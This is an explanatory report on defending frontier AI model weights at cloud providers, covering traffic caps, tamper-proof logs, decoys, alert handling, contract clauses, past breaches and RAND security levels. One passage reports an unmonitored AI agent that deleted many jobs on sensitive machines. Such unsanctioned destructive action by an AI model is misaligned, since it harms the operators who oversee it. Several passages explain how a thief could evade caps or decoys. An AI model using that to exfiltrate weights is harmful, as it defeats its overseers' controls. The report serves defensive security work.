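Weights are large, so a limit on how much data can leave a site makes them slow to steal. In May 2025 Anthropic announced "preliminary" limits on the systems that held its weights. It hoped eventually to set them so low that a thief who had broken through its other defences would still struggle to finish copying the weights before someone noticed. Setting up the limits also forced Anthropic to find out what data was leaving its systems and why, which helped it detect and respond to intrusions.

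The cap cannot be lower than the site's normal traffic. Suppose a site sends its users four million characters of text a second, or about 32 megabits, and the lab sets the cap at twice that. A thief can use the spare 32 megabits to copy a two-terabyte model in 5.8 days. If the lab sets the cap only 10% above normal traffic, copying takes 58 days, but users get slow or failed responses whenever demand rises by more than 10%. A thief who can reach five sites with the 10% margin could copy a fifth of the file from each and finish in under 12 days.

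A cap on outbound traffic gives the lab time, but somebody must notice the extra traffic. The cap also needs exceptions, because the lab must sometimes send a full set of weights to a new data centre. On rented machines, the provider usually runs the network equipment, so an intruder who controlled it could lift the cap. The lab can add a second limit in its own software, but an intruder in the host software could bypass that too. Neither limit prevents someone from stealing a disk that holds the weights.

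### Logs the provider cannot alter

A lab can copy each log entry, within seconds, to a system run by the lab itself or by a different company, and set that system to refuse deletions. If an intruder later edits the provider's logs, the two copies will no longer match. Cloudflare's copies of Okta's logs gave it a longer record than Okta's dashboard did. Storing access logs for weights should cost little, since few programs have a reason to open the weights.

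The copy can contain only what the provider recorded. If the provider does not log its own staff's access, or an intruder switches logging off, the lab receives nothing. An unexpected gap in the logs should therefore also raise an alarm.

In 2024, the Cyber Safety Review Board's Recommendation 10 asked cloud providers to log all access to customers' business data, including access by the provider itself. Customers should get these logs free, and providers should keep them for at least six months by default. Recommendation 5 said that logs should outlast a signing key by at least two years, but it covered only login systems and other systems whose compromise could expose a provider's whole cloud. The Board also wanted providers to analyse these logs continuously, and suggested keeping some valuable types for at least ten years.

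The longest noticing delay in the six breaches was 82 days, so six months would have covered all of them. It would not have covered the roughly 20 months that intruders reportedly spent inside F5, or the two years that may have passed between the theft of Microsoft's key and its discovery. Model weights are closer to a signing key than to ordinary business data, so a lab has good reason to ask for the longer period.

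### Decoys

A decoy is a file or login that nobody has a legitimate reason to use, so any use of it is suspicious. Anthropic's planned security measures in October 2024 included fake model weights, according to the page that tracks its Responsible Scaling Policy (Anthropic, 2026). Anthropic called those plans non-binding, but it also mentioned decoys in its May 2025 account of its security.

An intruder who copies every file will trigger the decoy alarm. If there are three decoys and one real set of weights, an intruder who copies one file at random has a 75% chance of triggering it. An intruder who first watches which file the machines load will avoid the decoys. The alarm also depends on the storage log, so it misses anyone who reads the disks directly.

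A decoy login can alert a lab to an intrusion that its provider has missed, much as 1Password noticed the misuse of its stolen session before Okta found the thief. The lab stores a false username and password beside the weights, and its own login system raises an alarm if anyone tries them. This costs almost nothing, but it works only if the thief tries the login.

### Making sure someone answers

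Every alert from a provider should have a named owner and a deputy, and go to a staffed security desk as well as an email list. The lab should trigger a harmless alarm twice a year, without telling the people on duty, and time their response. Such a test would probably have exposed LastPass's outdated list of recipients. Staff who leave or change jobs should have to hand over their alerts before they lose their old accounts.

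The lab and the provider's security team also need each other's phone numbers. They should agree in advance how to prove who is calling, because some of Microsoft's customers mistook real warnings for spam. The Board's recommendation 19 asked providers to check that victims of serious breaches had received the warning. These arrangements take some staff time, and they only help if the provider has noticed something or is willing to listen.

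Rehearsals should test the lab's own monitoring too. rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) describes an Anthropic employee who gave an AI agent an open-ended task on a group of machines with very sensitive resources. Monitoring covered neither the employee's AI use nor the agents it started. Anthropic found out only because one of the agents deleted many jobs. It believed the deletion was a mistake but had no record to confirm this. In another case, contractors at Anthropic's suppliers had obtained a key that gave them access to an unreleased model for about two weeks. Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning about it. Neither case involved weights, but in both the response depended on somebody noticing the problem.

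### What to put in the contract

The terms below are suggestions. They draw on the Board's recommendations about disclosure and on what went wrong at the five companies.

| Term | What the lab should ask for | The provider's likely objection |
|---|---|---|
| Notice on suspicion | A warning once there are reasonable grounds to suspect access to any system that stores, runs or controls the weights | Too many false alarms |
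| Deadline | A phone call within 24 hours and written notice within 72 | Early facts may be wrong |
| Raw evidence | Original log entries within 48 hours of a request | Logs may reveal other customers' data |
| Log retention | Two years after the model's retirement, including access by the provider's staff | Storage costs |
| Corrections | Within two working days of finding a significant error | Lawyers may see them as admissions |
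| Subcontractors | The same duties for landlords, site managers and support firms | Existing contracts may not allow it |
| Outside investigator | A firm agreed in advance, whose factual findings go to both sides | Loss of legal privilege |

A clause on notice could read:

> The provider will telephone the lab's security contact within 24 hours of having reasonable grounds to suspect unauthorised access to any system that stores, runs or controls access to the lab's weights. This applies whether or not the provider has confirmed a loss, and regardless of whose security failed.

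The final phrase, about whose security failed, covers a thief who uses the lab's own stolen password, a case that Google's and Amazon's standard terms leave out. The clause also covers more than theft. In a June 2026 policy proposal, Anthropic (2026) defined a critical safety incident to include the "unauthorized exfiltration" of a model's weights, even if no one is hurt. That definition would make a better law than California's, but a contract that used the same words would let the provider wait until it had confirmed the copying.

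False alarms would probably take up little of the lab's time. If a provider reported 50 suspicions a year and each took the lab two working days to check, that would take 100 days, less than half of one employee's working year. The provider's objection to sharing logs is stronger, because an intruder in the host software may have affected many customers. The outside investigator could read the full logs and pass on only the entries that concern the lab.

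Legal privilege is the hardest objection to answer, because a provider will not want to pay for a report that customers could use to sue it. A lab urgently needs the investigator's list of dates, files and accounts, but it can manage without the investigator's opinions on fault. The two sides could agree that the investigator gives the list to both of them and the opinions only to the provider's lawyers.

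OpenAI's contract with CoreWeave has some of these terms, including joint investigation and some coverage of subcontractors. A small lab has less bargaining power and may have to choose its provider partly by the terms it offers. Even a large lab can't enforce a duty to report a breach it never learns about, so a contract works best alongside separate logs and decoys.

### How much time would these measures have saved?

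The estimates below are judgements of how much each measure would save if it worked and nothing else changed. Some of the savings overlap, so adding them up would overstate the total.

| Breach | What went wrong | Measure | Estimated saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| RSA | It did not say whether seeds were missing | Raw evidence | None on the first warning; up to 81 days on the decision to replace devices |
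| DigiNotar | Its automatic check was out of order | Rehearsed alarm | About 8 days |
| DigiNotar | It told nobody | Notice on suspicion | About 41 days |
| Okta 2022 | It waited for its contractor's report | Notice on suspicion, covering subcontractors | About 59 days |
| LastPass | Copying the backups raised no alarm | Decoy among the backups | 55 to 75 days, if the thief opened it |
| LastPass | Amazon's alert went to the wrong people | Named owner | 18 days |
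| LastPass | It waited for confirmation | Notice on suspicion | About 27 days |
| Microsoft | Most victims had no detailed log | Free logs, with an alarm | 0 to 32 days |
| Microsoft | It left a wrong explanation in place | Duty to correct errors | At least three months on the correction |
| Okta 2023 | It looked for the cause at its customers | Direct line to security staff | About 11 days |

The table omits customer-held keys, confidential computing and caps because they mainly limit what a thief can take. A cap would not have stopped the theft of Microsoft's signing key, because a signing key is tiny.

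A clause requiring notice on suspicion saves the most time overall, but it can only shorten the delay after the provider has seen something. With such a clause, DigiNotar's customers would have heard 33 days after the first intrusion, and Okta's customers in 2022 would have heard after six days. LastPass's customers would still have waited 65 days, even if a named owner had acted on Amazon's first alert. Only Okta's six days is shorter than the 9.3 days needed to copy a terabyte at ten megabits per second. To catch a theft that slow before it finishes, a lab would need decoys or alarms that go off during the copying.

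The estimate for Microsoft is the least certain, because other victims who had the same log might have missed what the State Department's analysts caught. Nobody knows which victim the group entered first.

### What Anthropic promises, and what RAND recommends

Anthropic does not promise that its published security standard will stop the most capable thieves. Its February 2026 risk report excludes state programmes that specifically target the company, about ten other groups with similar resources, and insiders with persistent access to systems that process weights. The report lists ten controls, including caps, approved storage locations, and a rule that a second employee must approve access to weights. Another control blocks sensitive operations from outside approved networks, which should make a stolen login useless on a thief's own machine.

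The August 2026 report kept the same limits, according to rud.is, and Anthropic added that no frontier lab could yet stop such attackers. Anthropic expected the problem to grow as it added computing sites from providers with uneven security. It blacked out caveats on six of the ten controls, so outsiders cannot tell which ones have important gaps. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger thezvi (2026) praised the company's openness about its failures but called the exclusion of state attackers "no good" because the theft of its strongest model would be so harmful.

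It is less clear whether a cloud provider's staff count as insiders. Anthropic's policy excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders" until the company widened the exclusion in May 2025. The forum post *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* argued that most readers would take "insiders" to mean Anthropic's own employees. An Anthropic employee replied in the comments that theft by a provider's executives was outside the policy's scope. The post's author estimated that this reading would raise the number of excluded people from between 50 and 100 to between 2,000 and 3,000. The employee doubted that thousands of people at Anthropic's partners had authorised access to the weights, and the author answered that anyone who could reach the machines mattered, authorised or not.

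The paper's point is the stronger one for a lab that wants to know where it is exposed, because a thief does not need permission. Anthropic requires partners that host its models to have equivalent controls, including audit logs and protection against insiders, but its published summary of those controls does not mention a duty to report a breach.

*Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the US research institute RAND, defines the five levels usually used to judge the security of model weights. Level 1 is meant to stop amateurs, level 3 to stop criminal syndicates and reduce the risk from insiders, level 4 to stop the routine operations of leading state hackers, and level 5 to withstand the highest-priority operations of the most capable states. Anthropic's standard appears to fall short of level 3 on insiders because it does not cover those with the most access.

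No lab can reach level 5 by adding software to an ordinary data centre. The first version of a standard for level 5 focuses on things that take years to plan, such as buildings, hardware and specialist staff. The Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* describes a task force with more than 50 participants from labs, data centres, chip companies and government. Its co-leader, Thiergart, said in *Security* (2025) that it aimed to give US labs the option of level 5 within three years, by mid-2028. The US standards institute NIST published a draft on AI data centre security in August 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026). The draft analyses threats and gaps and makes basic recommendations.

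### Does the lab need its own hardware?

The forum post makes the best case for the view that only hardware under the lab's control is good enough. A lab that rents machines probably has no access to the cameras around them, and it cannot be sure that the provider's entry records are complete or even that the servers are where the provider says they are. A skilled team with unlimited physical access could extract the weights, and the provider could alter the evidence afterwards. TEE.fail, published at about the same time, supports the claim that encryption alone will not stop such a team.

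RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* describes a stricter design that divides the site into separate parts and uses links that physically allow data to flow only one way. Its designers believe it could be built today with proven technology. But the software is fixed, few people may enter and outside connections are limited, so they recommend it for national security, emergency response and trials rather than general use.

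A lab that owned its hardware would still have to trust chip makers, builders, guards and its own administrators, and it would have to match the experience of companies that have run data centres for decades. Anthropic's plans show how hard this is. In May 2026 it doubted that isolated networks would be feasible within one to two years. By October it had built prototypes to measure how much isolation would slow its work, but had put less effort into physical security to match. It planned to run some models in isolated environments soon, and it set new goals for the physical security of its own data centres.

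Isolation can also reduce what a lab sees. Anthropic supplies versions of Claude to US government users through Amazon's Secret and Top Secret clouds, and it reported in February 2026 that it did not monitor how they were used. These sites may be harder to break into than an ordinary data centre, but Anthropic probably depends even more on others to tell it about a break-in.

Without better evidence, a sensible compromise is for the lab to keep its newest and most dangerous models at a few sites where it controls the hardware, and to send a model to the big clouds only when it is ready to sell the model there. This would leave fewer places where a thief could steal an unreleased model. It would not protect the models that customers use most, because Anthropic sells those through Amazon, Google and Microsoft, and each company needs a working copy.
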